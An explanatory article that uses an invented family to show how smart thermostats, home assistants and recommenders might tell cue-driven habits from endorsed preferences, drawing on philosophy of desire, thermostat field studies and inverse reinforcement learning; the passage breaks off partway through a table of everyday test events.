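# How household AI can tell habits from endorsed preferences

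## Household agents, habits and endorsed preferences

A household agent is software that observes a home and changes its heating, lighting, media or other devices, with or without a request from the residents. Familiar examples are learning thermostats, home assistants and the recommendation software in media players. Many adjust to a household's routines, on the reasonable assumption that people mostly do what they want. But a routine can also come from a familiar cue, a factory default, a passing circumstance or a slip from an aim the person still holds. An agent that copies such a routine may keep a home in a state that no resident would choose.

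A learning thermostat records the air temperature, the target temperatures people set and the time of each change. Some models also use a motion sensor or a phone's location to estimate whether anyone is home. The thermostat controls only when the boiler or heat pump runs and up to what temperature. A home assistant takes requests by voice or through an app and can control lamps, plugs, blinds, locks and speakers. It stores the state of each connected device and the words of each request, so its record may include a sentence such as "keep the hall light off after ten". Media players and smart screens use a recommender system, software that ranks films, songs or clips by predicting what someone will pick or stay with. The system records plays, pauses, skips, searches and abandoned episodes. It also controls the order of titles on the screen and often what plays next. This makes the record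 harder to interpret, because an episode that started automatically looks like one someone watched unless somebody stopped it.

Most of this evidence consists of implicit signals, meaning behaviour that an agent treats as evidence of a preference although the person did not mean it as an instruction. Turning a dial, skipping a song or doing nothing can each be an implicit signal. An override is an act that reverses or replaces something the agent did or scheduled. People can also say what they want. A standing instruction is an explicit request that should hold until the person withdraws it or it expires, like the one about the hall light. A commitment is a standing instruction in which someone asks the agent to help hold them to an aim against their own later impulses, such as "don't start another episode after eleven, even if I ask".

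### An invented household

Mara, Joel and their teenage daughter Ines are an invented family who share a living room. Mara has said that she wants to burn less gas, but on most evenings she raises the heating from 19 to 22 °C when she sits down on the sofa at nine. Joel gets cold easily. The player in the living room starts the next episode automatically.

The thermostat records a time, two temperatures and perhaps movement in the room. Several explanations fit those data, and each calls for a different response from the agent. Sitting down may have become a cue for Mara to turn up the heat, whether or not she is cold. She may want three more degrees while she sits still, and intend to save gas at other hours. She may be doing it for Joel. Or she may intend every evening to leave the dial alone, but turn it up anyway and be annoyed with herself by ten.

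### Habits and their look-alikes

A habit is a tendency to act that forms when a person often repeats an action in the presence of the same cue, until the cue itself triggers the action. This is close to the definition that Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) call the classic one in psychology, a learned association between a stimulus and a response (*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*). In BBC Science Focus' *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time*, the psychologist Benjamin Gardner said that getting into work automatically triggers him to make a cup of tea. A household example might be reaching for the hall light switch on the way to bed.

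*The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* (Dutriaux et al., 2023) instead treats regularity as the fundamental property of a habit. It defines a habitual behaviour as one that a person performs regularly in situations that allow it. On that view, attending mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights on leaving a room. The difference matters for a household agent because its record shows regularity. On the cue-based definition, Mara's turning the dial at nine each evening is evidence of a habit, but the record would look the same if she decided afresh each time that she was cold.

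An action is cue-driven if a familiar situation prompts it even when the person no longer wants its result, and goal-directed if it changes with the value of the result to that person. Suppose the living room is already warm one evening because the oven has been on. If Mara turns up the heating anyway, that suggests her action is cue-driven, whereas leaving it alone suggests it is goal-directed. Psychologists use the same idea in laboratory tests.

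An endorsed preference is one that a person affirms on reflection, knowing the relevant facts and free of pressure. For example, someone who has seen the heating bill and is under no pressure may still want a cool bedroom at night. A person may not act on an endorsed preference every day. An exception is a departure from routine caused by a temporary circumstance, such as running the heating all day while a grandparent stays for a week. A lapse is an action that departs from an aim the person still endorses, as when someone who resolved to stop watching at eleven watches a third episode after that but still thinks eleven was the right time to stop.

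An indulgence is not always a lapse. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) disputes the view that people with high self-control rigidly resist temptation. It cites one study in which such people ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that had demanded self-control. Someone who has decided to allow themselves a late film on a Friday isn't departing from any aim by watching it, even if the video player's log for that night is identical to the log of a lapse.

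Habit drift is a gradual change in routine behaviour that the person did not decide on. For example, someone might turn off the bedside lamp a few minutes later each week until, over months, lights-out has slipped from half past ten to midnight. A change of mind is a change in the endorsed preference itself. A person who learns that their cold bedroom is causing damp and concludes that it should be warmer has changed their mind, even if they have not yet touched the thermostat.

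### Desires about desires

The idea of endorsement owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A Pomona College lecture page on Frankfurt's paper defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves them. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug.

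Frankfurt then compares three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, but it does. The willing addict would also take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he is delighted with his condition. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt reserved that term for creatures with no second-order volitions at all, including animals and young children, but most adults are in a milder version of the same position about much of their own home. Someone who has dimmed the same lamp for years may never have formed a view on the habit. It is then unendorsed, but an agent would be wrong to treat it as something they reject.

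If this is the right structure, Mara may have a first-order desire for a warmer room and a second-order volition that her wish to save gas should prevail. But a desire does not gain authority just because it is about another desire. Lecture notes from MIT describe a person who wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful, a case borrowed from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, and a second-order desire implanted by hypnosis. Appealing to a third-order desire does not help, because a hypnotist could have implanted that too, and the same is true at every higher level. Frankfurt replied that people identify with certain desires. He later spoke of a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

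According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson bases the authority instead on a person's judgement that the action makes sense in terms of their values, and Michael Bratman bases it on whether motives conform to the person's policies. The definition of an endorsed preference used above is closer to Watson's view. Its conditions about facts and pressure exclude the hypnotist case and cast doubt on the strawberries case. They don't settle the regress, but for a thermostat they probably don't have to. Learning what Mara thinks of 22 °C when she has the gas figures in front of her and nobody is shivering next to her would already achieve a lot.

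It is easy to confuse endorsing an act with intending or planning it. A smoker who wishes they were free of cigarettes may still buy a packet in the afternoon for the evening. They plan and intend to smoke that evening, but they do not endorse it. Someone who turns up a song when it comes on may be entirely glad they did, though they had not planned to. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that "endorsement" covers two distinct things that theories of autonomy need to separate, so a person's answer may depend on which one they are asked about.

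*The Addict in Us all* (Dill and Holton, 2014) describes how people come to pursue things they judge worthless. Some desires depend on reasons, so a person's desire for a new gadget fades after they read bad reviews. Others form through past reward, revive when a cue appears and persist after the person has concluded that the thing is bad for them. Dill and Holton treat habits as separate from both kinds of desire. They argue that a person can override a habit they notice as it happens, but that noticing a craving does not remove its force. Pointing out the behavior may therefore be enough if Ines reaches for the remote without noticing, but probably not if she badly wants to know how the story ends, since she will already be aware of that.

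### Habitual does not mean unwanted

What triggers an act and whether the person endorses it are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | Endorsed on reflection | Not endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue-driven** | Turning off the hall light on the way to bed without a thought, and being glad it is off | Switching on the television on sitting down, on an evening set aside for reading |
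| **Goal-directed and deliberate** | Raising the heating for a guest who has a cold | Weighing up tomorrow's early start, choosing a third episode anyway and regretting the choice |

A person can endorse a cue-driven act, as in the top left-hand cell. The act would continue even if its result were unwanted, but the result may be welcome for now. Someone who habitually turns off the hall light might do so on the one night when a guest needs it, and still be right to value the habit on all the others. Frankfurt's willing addict also belongs in this cell, as do many habits that people regard as part of who they are. Melnikoff and colleagues describe research by Verplanken and Sui in which self-esteem was higher among people who felt that value-related habits, such as buying ecological products, reflected their true selves.

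Many behaviors still fall in the right-hand column. Melnikoff and colleagues note that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten manage it in a given year. An agent that treated every habit as unwanted would start interfering with the hall light, while one that treated every habit as a wish would lock in the television habit or Mara's 22 °C setting. On the facts so far, that setting could belong in any of the four cells.

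### How much of daily life is habitual

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, measured how often habit and intention coincide. They prompted 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for seven days and asked about what they were doing at that moment. The study distinguishes habitual instigation, where habit selects the action, from habitual execution, where habit helps the action run smoothly once begun. A regular tea drinker may consciously decide to make tea, then get the cup, teabag and water without paying attention to these steps.

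*Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same data and describes the procedure in more detail. Each text message arrived at a random time within a two-hour window that the participant had chosen, and answers counted if they came within 30 minutes. Participants returned 3,755 of a possible 4,410 reports. To measure instigation, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the decision to act was something they did "automatically" and "without thinking".

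Rebar and colleagues found that 65% of behaviours were started out of habit, 88% were carried out habitually and 76% were in line with intention. The 88% is less striking than it sounds, because an action counted if habit made any part of it easier. The 65% is well above the earlier estimates of 35–43% that *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) cites.

Even without the raw data, the two shares of 65% and 76% fix a minimum overlap. They add up to 141% of all behaviours, so at least 41% must have been both habitually instigated and intended:

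65% + 76% − 100% = 41%

In the study, 46% of acts were both started by habit and intended, according to the University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). The university takes this to suggest that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt the ones that conflict. The figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Habit started 65% of acts and people intended 76%, so the expected overlap would be about 49% if habit and intention were unrelated, slightly more than the study found. People intended about 71% of the acts that habit had started and about 86% of the rest. Even if an agent could tell that an act was habitual, it should therefore still assume the person probably intended it, but with less confidence than for other acts.

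By subtraction, 19% of behaviours were habitually instigated and unintended. Young gives one sixth, apparently counting only acts that were habitual in both instigation and execution.

None of these figures measures endorsement. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, says the last question in each prompt asked how much people had wanted to do what they were doing. Silicon Canals, a website that reported on the full paper, says the question asked about "a plan or a goal", and that a person might say yes because of some general past intention. The smoker with the afternoon packet would count as acting in line with intention, while someone drinking an unplanned but welcome cup of tea might not.

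The ratings rely on self-report, but people may not accurately report processes they are unaware of, and they tend to attribute habitual actions to their intentions. The questions also measured automaticity in general, without checking whether repetition had produced it. The analysis then converted the sliding-scale ratings to yes or no. McLaurin and colleagues report an average instigation rating of 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so a different cutoff could noticeably change the 65% figure. The participants were volunteers, and 71% were female.

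McLaurin and colleagues also found that people acted more habitually when they were sleepier than usual for them, but the effect was small. Each extra point on a ten-point sleepiness scale was associated with 0.14 points more habit on the seven-point scale. Even if Mara were four points sleepier than usual when she used the dial at nine in the evening, that would add only about half a point. An effect this small is a weak reason to discount what a tired person does.

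Silicon Canals reports that the researchers suspect they undercounted the smallest habits, such as locking a door or flicking a light switch, because a survey prompt is too slow to catch them. This gap matters more for household agents because acts of that size make up much of what a thermostat or home assistant records.

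## What a thermostat's record shows

An ecobee thermostat records temperatures, motion, humidity and how long the heating or cooling has run, with a new entry every five minutes, according to Meier and colleagues (2019). Running time is poor evidence of what people want, because a boiler runs longer on a cold night to hold the same 19 °C. A learning thermostat relies more on adjustments on the dial or in the app, edits to the schedule, signs that someone is home, and long periods when nobody touches it.

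Discomfort is the obvious explanation for a thermostat override, and there is good evidence for it. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) used data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to model how long people take to override a change in the set temperature. On average, people made overrides of 2 °F (about 1 °C) after roughly 30 minutes and overrides of 8 °F after only 15. Larger overrides came sooner, as you would expect if people were reacting to how cold or hot they felt. A habit triggered by a cue such as sitting down on the sofa wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the pattern is an average over thousands of homes, and plenty of individual overrides could have another cause.

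The thermostat's readings may also not show a person's discomfort. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, lists the temperature of surrounding surfaces and the movement of air among the conditions that matter, alongside air temperature and humidity. If Mara's sofa stands next to a cold window, she may feel chilly there at a temperature that suited her in the kitchen.

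Even the temperature a person chooses can be misleading. In *How ecobee’s Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role*, an interview with Gill and Arcilla (2026) for ecobee's website, the researcher Michael Blair described people who come in from the heat and set the air conditioning very low to cool the house faster. A lower setting doesn't cool the house faster, and someone who enters 18 °C may just want the house to reach 23 °C quickly.

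### Nest's two rules

Nest's white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes how the Nest Learning Thermostat then turned such entries into a schedule. The software treated every interaction as a statement of the temperature the user preferred at that time and on that day of the week, and a lack of interaction as satisfaction with the current temperature. It also considered the room temperature and whether anyone was home. The paper does not describe the present-day Smart Schedule, but any agent that learns from behaviour has to accept, reject or qualify its two assumptions about interaction and inaction.

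In trials before its original thermostat went on sale in 2011, Nest assumed that users wanted to save energy and had the thermostat turn the heating or cooling down to temperatures they had never set. Users were unhappy with this. When the thermostat came with a ready-made schedule, they over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than if it had started with no schedule. Nest concluded that the thermostat should not choose a temperature the customer hadn't selected.

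That policy protects people from a manufacturer's guess about their aims, but it also limits the thermostat to settings someone has already chosen at the dial. Mara wants to burn less gas, but if she has never set the dial to 18 °C, the thermostat will never use that setting.

Nest also gave some dial turns more weight than others, and its 2014 version gave energy-saving changes more weight than the previous version had. This bias may be sensible, but it came from the company's goals, not the users' behaviour. For its simulations, Nest selected thermostats whose owners had switched off automatic scheduling soon after installation, because their adjustments were "more indicative of actual user preference" than reactions to a learned schedule would be. The same reasoning counts against the first rule in ordinary use, because once a thermostat acts on what it has learned, some of the later dial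 turns are responses to the thermostat.

In one of Nest's examples, a user installed the device in mid-December and preferred 72 °F at nine in the morning, but a few weeks later repeatedly turned it down to 69 °F. The older software would have missed this change, while the new version changed the schedule. Nest also reported fewer adjustments with the new version in a placebo-controlled trial. Neither result shows why that user turned the dial, which could have been because of a new preference, a large bill or a visitor.

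### A visiting daughter and a week of play

In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied people who lived with an earlier version of the same product. They interviewed 23 people from 19 American households between February and September 2012, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks.

One man said in February that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat added the lower setting to its schedule. "We don't live by the clock," he said. Nest later wrote that its redesigned software was better at picking up "consistent and intentional" changes, but the family's changes were presumably both. They reflected the daughter's preference, which stopped being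 relevant when she left. In a record of dial turns alone, her visit would look much like the move from 72 to 69 °F that Nest presented as a success.

Another participant spent the first week constantly adjusting the temperature for fun. The thermostat learned from these experiments, and he found a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it, started again and limited himself to three changes a day. The new log was less chaotic but also less complete, because he held back adjustments to control what the device learned. A third participant wondered whether playing with his Nest so much had cost him an extra $300.

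Schedule edits are usually more deliberate than dial turns, but people can make them for reasons other than a preferred temperature. When one thermostat stopped detecting that the house was empty, a participant wrote a schedule to keep the air conditioning from running all day. Another participant deleted a clutter of small changes from the schedule the thermostat had learned.

Motion data were no easier to interpret. The Nest switched to an energy-saving temperature when its sensor had detected no movement for about two hours. One man was working at home when he noticed that the temperature had climbed to about 80 °F, because the thermostat had treated the house as empty. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. The log would show his movements but not that the thermostat was the reason for them. In four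 of the ten diary households, the feature made the opposite error and failed to switch on while people were out, which wasted energy.

Nine people said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that its learning worked poorly. Yang and Newman describe the nine as more than half of the participants, but that is true only of the 17 whose views they list. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or steady temperatures. The first rule works best in homes like these, where what people did last Tuesday is a good guide to what they will want next Tuesday. People who actively adjusted the temperature as circumstances changed had more trouble.

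The sample was also unusual. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and participants tended to be affluent and good with technology. If they struggled to work out what the device was learning, other users probably did no better. Later software could have fixed some faults, but Yang and Newman doubted that extra sensors would ever reveal everything users intended, and proposed letting people flag exceptions instead.

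### What a spell of extreme weather leaves behind

Weather, like a guest, can change how a household sets its thermostat. Brewer and Crozier (2026), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, found that households are likely to override their typical settings during extreme cold, whether or not there is an energy emergency. An agent that applied Nest's first rule without correcting for weather would learn a warmer schedule from a cold week. Whether this is a mistake depends on how long the changed preference lasts.

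Ge and Ho (2019), in *Energy Use and Temperature Habituation*, studied that question with data from 27,000 US households and found that responses to weather persisted for at least 30 days. They attribute this partly to transaction costs, meaning the time and attention it takes to change a setting, and partly to changes in what people preferred. A family that has left the heating high only because nobody has got round to lowering it would welcome an agent that restored the old setting, but a family that has grown used to the warmth would be annoyed.

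An earlier version of the research, *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation* (Ge and Ho, 2017), describes thermostats that reported minute by minute from February 2012 to March 2014. Close to half the time, one day's average set temperature differed from the next day's by no more than about a tenth of a degree. Ge and Ho call this persistence a habit, but it isn't necessarily one in the cue-based sense. The thermostats were programmable, so a schedule entered once would produce the same temperatures every day without further action.

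They also followed about 8,000 households that had overridden their settings during extreme weather. On the hottest days people set their homes cooler than usual, and the effect faded after about three days. Settings then rose above their usual level and peaked 23 days after the hot day. Ge and Ho explain this rise as a reaction to the cooler rooms. If that is right, an agent that averages a month of settings after a heatwave may be mixing two opposite, temporary responses, neither of which is the household's ordinary preference.

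It is harder to tell whether a household keeps a setting because it wants to or because changing it takes effort. Ge and Ho classed households that overrode the thermostat at least every three days, on average, as finding changes easy, and those that went 20 days or more between overrides as finding them hard. The first group responded more strongly to the weather. But a household that rarely touches the thermostat might find the app fiddly, or might be comfortable. Ge and Ho treat infrequent overrides as evidence that changes take effort, while Nest's second rule would treat the same entries as evidence of satisfaction.

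### When nobody touches the dial

One woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of raising the temperature. If that thermostat had followed Nest's second rule, it would have recorded her as satisfied on each of those days.

Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, found several other reasons why people leave a thermostat alone. The field experiment covered 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware and varied the default temperature and how often the system reset the room to it. Residents tended to stay near the default under every version. A follow-up survey suggested that the main reasons were the effort of repeatedly changing the setting, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they didn't believe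 they could change it.

*Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* reports an experiment in an office building. Lowering the default by 1 °C reduced the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. The study attributes 65% of this, or about a quarter of a degree, to the occupants' behaviour. That effect is modest, but it would not exist if settings recorded only what people wanted. The default had less influence on people who had adjusted their thermostats often before the experiment. Dormitories and offices differ from homes in who pays for the heating and who feels entitled to change it, so the effect may not be the same size in homes, though people there probably leave settings alone for the same reasons.

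*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, by Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), provides a better case for reading silence as acceptance. They randomly encouraged households to activate a feature that reduced air conditioning in the afternoon, when electricity cost most. Rooms became warmer than people preferred, mainly in homes where someone was usually in during the day. Those people seldom overrode the feature, which Blonz and colleagues take as a sign that they would accept slight discomfort to save money. This inference is more convincing than it would be in a dormitory because the households already owned the thermostats, had chosen to turn the feature on and stood to gain from it. Still, some may not have connected a warm room with a setting they had activated weeks before.

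How much an agent can learn from silence depends on what a dissatisfied person would have done. Suppose, with invented figures, that a satisfied person leaves the dial alone on 95% of evenings, and a dissatisfied person who knows how to use it does so on 30%. If the agent starts with even odds, one quiet evening raises the probability of satisfaction to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

Now suppose that a dissatisfied person doubts that the dial works, and so leaves it alone on 90% of evenings. The same quiet evening raises the probability to only

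0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

Ten evenings without an adjustment would raise the estimate to only 63%, and even that figure depends on counting each evening as independent evidence. That assumption is doubtful because someone who thinks the dial is useless today will probably think so tomorrow.

When a household overrides its thermostat's schedule and then leaves the setting alone, it can be hard to tell why. Blair, Alizamir and Wang (2026) found in *The Impact of Climate Change*, an analysis of ecobee data published in *Management Science*, that households which often override their schedules stay at the new temperature for long periods and then return only partway to the schedule. In an article from the business school UVA Darden, Alizamir says that some people use the "hold" function, which keeps the thermostat at a chosen temperature, and then forget to cancel it. Nest's rules would count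 such an episode twice, first as a stated preference and then as hours of satisfaction. But a family that stays at 21 °C may have discovered that it likes that temperature, and a partial return fits either explanation.

The same analysis compared households in the same city that switched between heating and cooling themselves with those that left the choice to the thermostat. The automated households responded less to swings in outdoor temperature, and their heating use stayed higher. Alizamir explains that people who choose the mode themselves tend to turn the system off in spring and autumn, while an automated system keeps alternating between heating and cooling. An automated home's log for April may therefore include a good deal of heating that nobody decided on that month, with no recorded objection. Since households chose whether to automate, other differences between them could explain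 part of the gap. The data also predate the pandemic, which changed how much time many people spend at home.

### Overrides that cancelled the savings

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence of how smart thermostats affect energy use. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. Researchers offered free smart thermostats to a randomly chosen half of the households, and the rest kept the thermostats they had. Over 18 months, according to the November 2024 revision, the new thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas.

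The gas result is more informative because the estimates were precise enough to reject the prediction. For electricity, the standard error was about 2% of average use, so the experiments could easily have missed a saving of 1.3%.

Brandon and colleagues then looked for an explanation in almost four million logged events from 372 of the homes. Households did program economical schedules, with an average heating temperature of about 64 °F (18 °C), below the 68 °F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But they also overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually choosing settings that use more energy, warmer in winter and cooler in summer. The 10% of households with the most frequent overrides used about 0.45 therms more gas a day than the control group, which averaged 1.42. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as causal, because it groups households by what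 they did after they received the thermostat.

The case for calling these overrides lapses is that people chose the schedule in advance, apparently with savings in mind, and abandoned it when they felt uncomfortable. An app let them do this easily from the sofa. Mara's evenings would fit this description. On this view, the schedule reflects the endorsed preference, and an agent that learned from the overrides would learn the wrong thing.

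But the schedule is not obviously a better guide than the override. A person who programs 64 °F at midday is guessing how it will feel at nine in the evening, when the person who overrides it can feel the temperature. The thermostat also showed users how their settings compared with those of similar households and rated them for efficiency, so some may have scheduled a temperature they thought they ought to want. Those schedules may not meet the condition that an endorsed preference should be free of pressure.

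Some overrides were probably planned. A few households scheduled about 55 °F in the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and then overrode the schedule to raise the temperature at a different time every afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues point out that people would do this if they left home at a regular hour but came back at an irregular one.

The thermostat's design may also have biased the count toward overrides that used more energy. When someone overrode the schedule in a way that saved energy, the device prompted them to make the change permanent. If they agreed, they didn't need to repeat the override the next day. Brandon and colleagues mention no such prompt for changes that used more energy, so those overrides would have kept appearing in the log.

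The log also doesn't show who made each change. One person may have programmed the schedule, and another who never agreed to it may have overridden it. A father in Yang and Newman's study set his schedule by hand because he thought his family chose needlessly high or low temperatures, but his family might have disagreed.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that a desire for comfort explains much of this behaviour more easily than a desire to save energy. That seems right about what moved people at the time, and the finding that larger overrides come sooner supports it, but it doesn't establish that they endorsed the choice afterwards. Some surely did. Five of Yang and Newman's participants said explicitly that they preferred comfort to saving energy, so for them a warmer room was not a lapse. We have no comparable answer from the California households, so it would be a mistake to treat their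 1.7 overrides a day as either failures of will or considered preferences.

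## Testing whether a repeated action is habit or choice

The California households' overrides would be easier to judge if someone had asked people why they made them. Without answers, an agent has to infer what people value from what they do, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and software learns by trial and error to earn high scores. In the inverse version, the software starts with a record of someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

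The method can work well at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps applied it to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved route quality by 16–24%.

Any such method needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their values. A common one is that people choose better options more often but make random errors:

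probability of an action ∝ e^(α × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows, errors become rare. Suppose Mara turns up the heating on 90% of the evenings she spends on the sofa. With α set to 1, the agent would infer that turning it up is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more to her than leaving it alone. It would infer the same value if sitting down triggered the action and she did not want the warmth. A reward function made from the logarithm of each action's frequency only restates how often Mara turns up the heating, but, as Rawat and Rust point out, such a function always fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

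### Any values can fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce them, so the observer can't tell from the actions alone what the person values.

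Three of the pairs of values and decision rules that Armstrong and Mindermann construct are absurd but fit Mara's behavior perfectly. In the first, she values nothing and would act the same way whatever she valued. In the second, she values each thing she does at the moment she does it and never makes a mistake. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the action she values least. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

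Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits the person's behaviour, one short instruction (apply the planner to the reward function) produces a full description of that behaviour, and a few more turn the description into any of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

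The true pair of planner and values is probably much longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, and someone might dispute it. Another of their results is harder to dispute because it holds however simple the true pair is. If one reverses everything a person values, and also reverses the planner so that it pursues the opposite of the values it is given, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. An agent therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mara likes being warm or hates it.

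Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that an agent also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or how they go wrong. A thermostat's designer can safely assume that people don't systematically seek out temperatures they hate, which rules out the reversed Mara. But every explanation of her evenings that we have considered so far is sensible, so the designer also needs assumptions about the particular ways sensible people depart from their own values.

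### Allowing for temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers people's preferences from their choices while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

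One departure is a false belief, and the other is hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, with the steepest fall at the start. In a simple version, a person divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, they value the second at 110/2 = $55 and take the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they compare 100/31 = $3.23 with 110/32 = $3.44 and prefer to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Mara would fit this pattern if she resolved at lunchtime to leave the heating alone and then raised it at nine.

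Evans and colleagues simulated people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. A "naive" person who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation there. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route. Given a record of someone's walks, the software calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error are.

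In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model without temptation would infer that they preferred doughnuts and treat the café visit as random error. The software put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59, because the detour made sense for someone avoiding doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, though the seven-point margin of error means opinion could be evenly split. Both results are uncertain, but one detour was enough to outweigh two purchases. Similarly, if Mara started leaving her phone in the kitchen so that she couldn't reach the thermostat app from the sofa, that would be better evidence of what she wants than another week of dial turns.

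Allowing for false beliefs also helps. In another simulation, the noodle shop is closed, and the person may have walked that way because they thought it was open. A thermostat could likewise account for people who set the air conditioning very low because they mistakenly think it will cool the house faster.

These gains depend on many assumptions. Evans and colleagues chose the list of departures, limited how strong each could be, assumed beforehand that all values within those limits were equally likely, and used a toy town with a known map. Their list also leaves out habits. If sitting on the sofa simply triggers Mara to turn the dial, their software would have to attribute the turn to a preference, a temptation, a false belief or random error. Rawat and Rust found that, by 2026, researchers had done relatively little to adapt these methods to people who aren't fully rational.

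Evans and colleagues judged their software partly by whether people drew the same conclusions, which is a doubtful standard for habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a character who walked home from work by the same route either twice or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two walks expected the character to take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. In a study of virtual mazes that Gershman and colleagues cite, most participants missed half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. People seem to treat repetition as some evidence of habit, but they may still expect more planning than there is. Gershman and colleagues also acknowledge that eight walks could instead suggest a stronger liking for the route.

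### Changing the result or removing the cue

Psychologists who study habits have a more direct method, which is to change the situation and see whether the action continues. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard version with rats:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then an injection that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them.
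3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers any pellets, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

If the rat presses less than rats that still like the pellets, its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses just as much, researchers usually call the action a habit. The lever delivers nothing in the third step because otherwise the rat could learn from the unpleasant pellets during the test.

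The amount of practice poorly predicts whether an action becomes a habit. In some experiments, about 360 rewarded lever presses were enough to produce a habit, but in another, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054. The lever in that experiment worked only while a tone was on, and rats earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When Bouton's group changed the procedure so that rats earned a pellet during every tone, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result becomes predictable. If people are similar, a heating dial that works every time would encourage habits more than an unreliable one, regardless of how many evenings of use are logged.

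A second test removes the cue instead of changing the result. Bouton reports that habits weaken when an animal moves to a different place, and that they depend more on the animal's surroundings than goal-directed actions do.

Nobody would want a household agent to run experiments like these on its residents, but ordinary life supplies similar events.

| Event | What changes | If the sofa triggers the action | If Mara acts for warmth | What could mislead the agent |
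|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oven has already warmed the living room | The extra heat loses its value | She turns the dial anyway | She leaves it alone | She may not have noticed the warmth |
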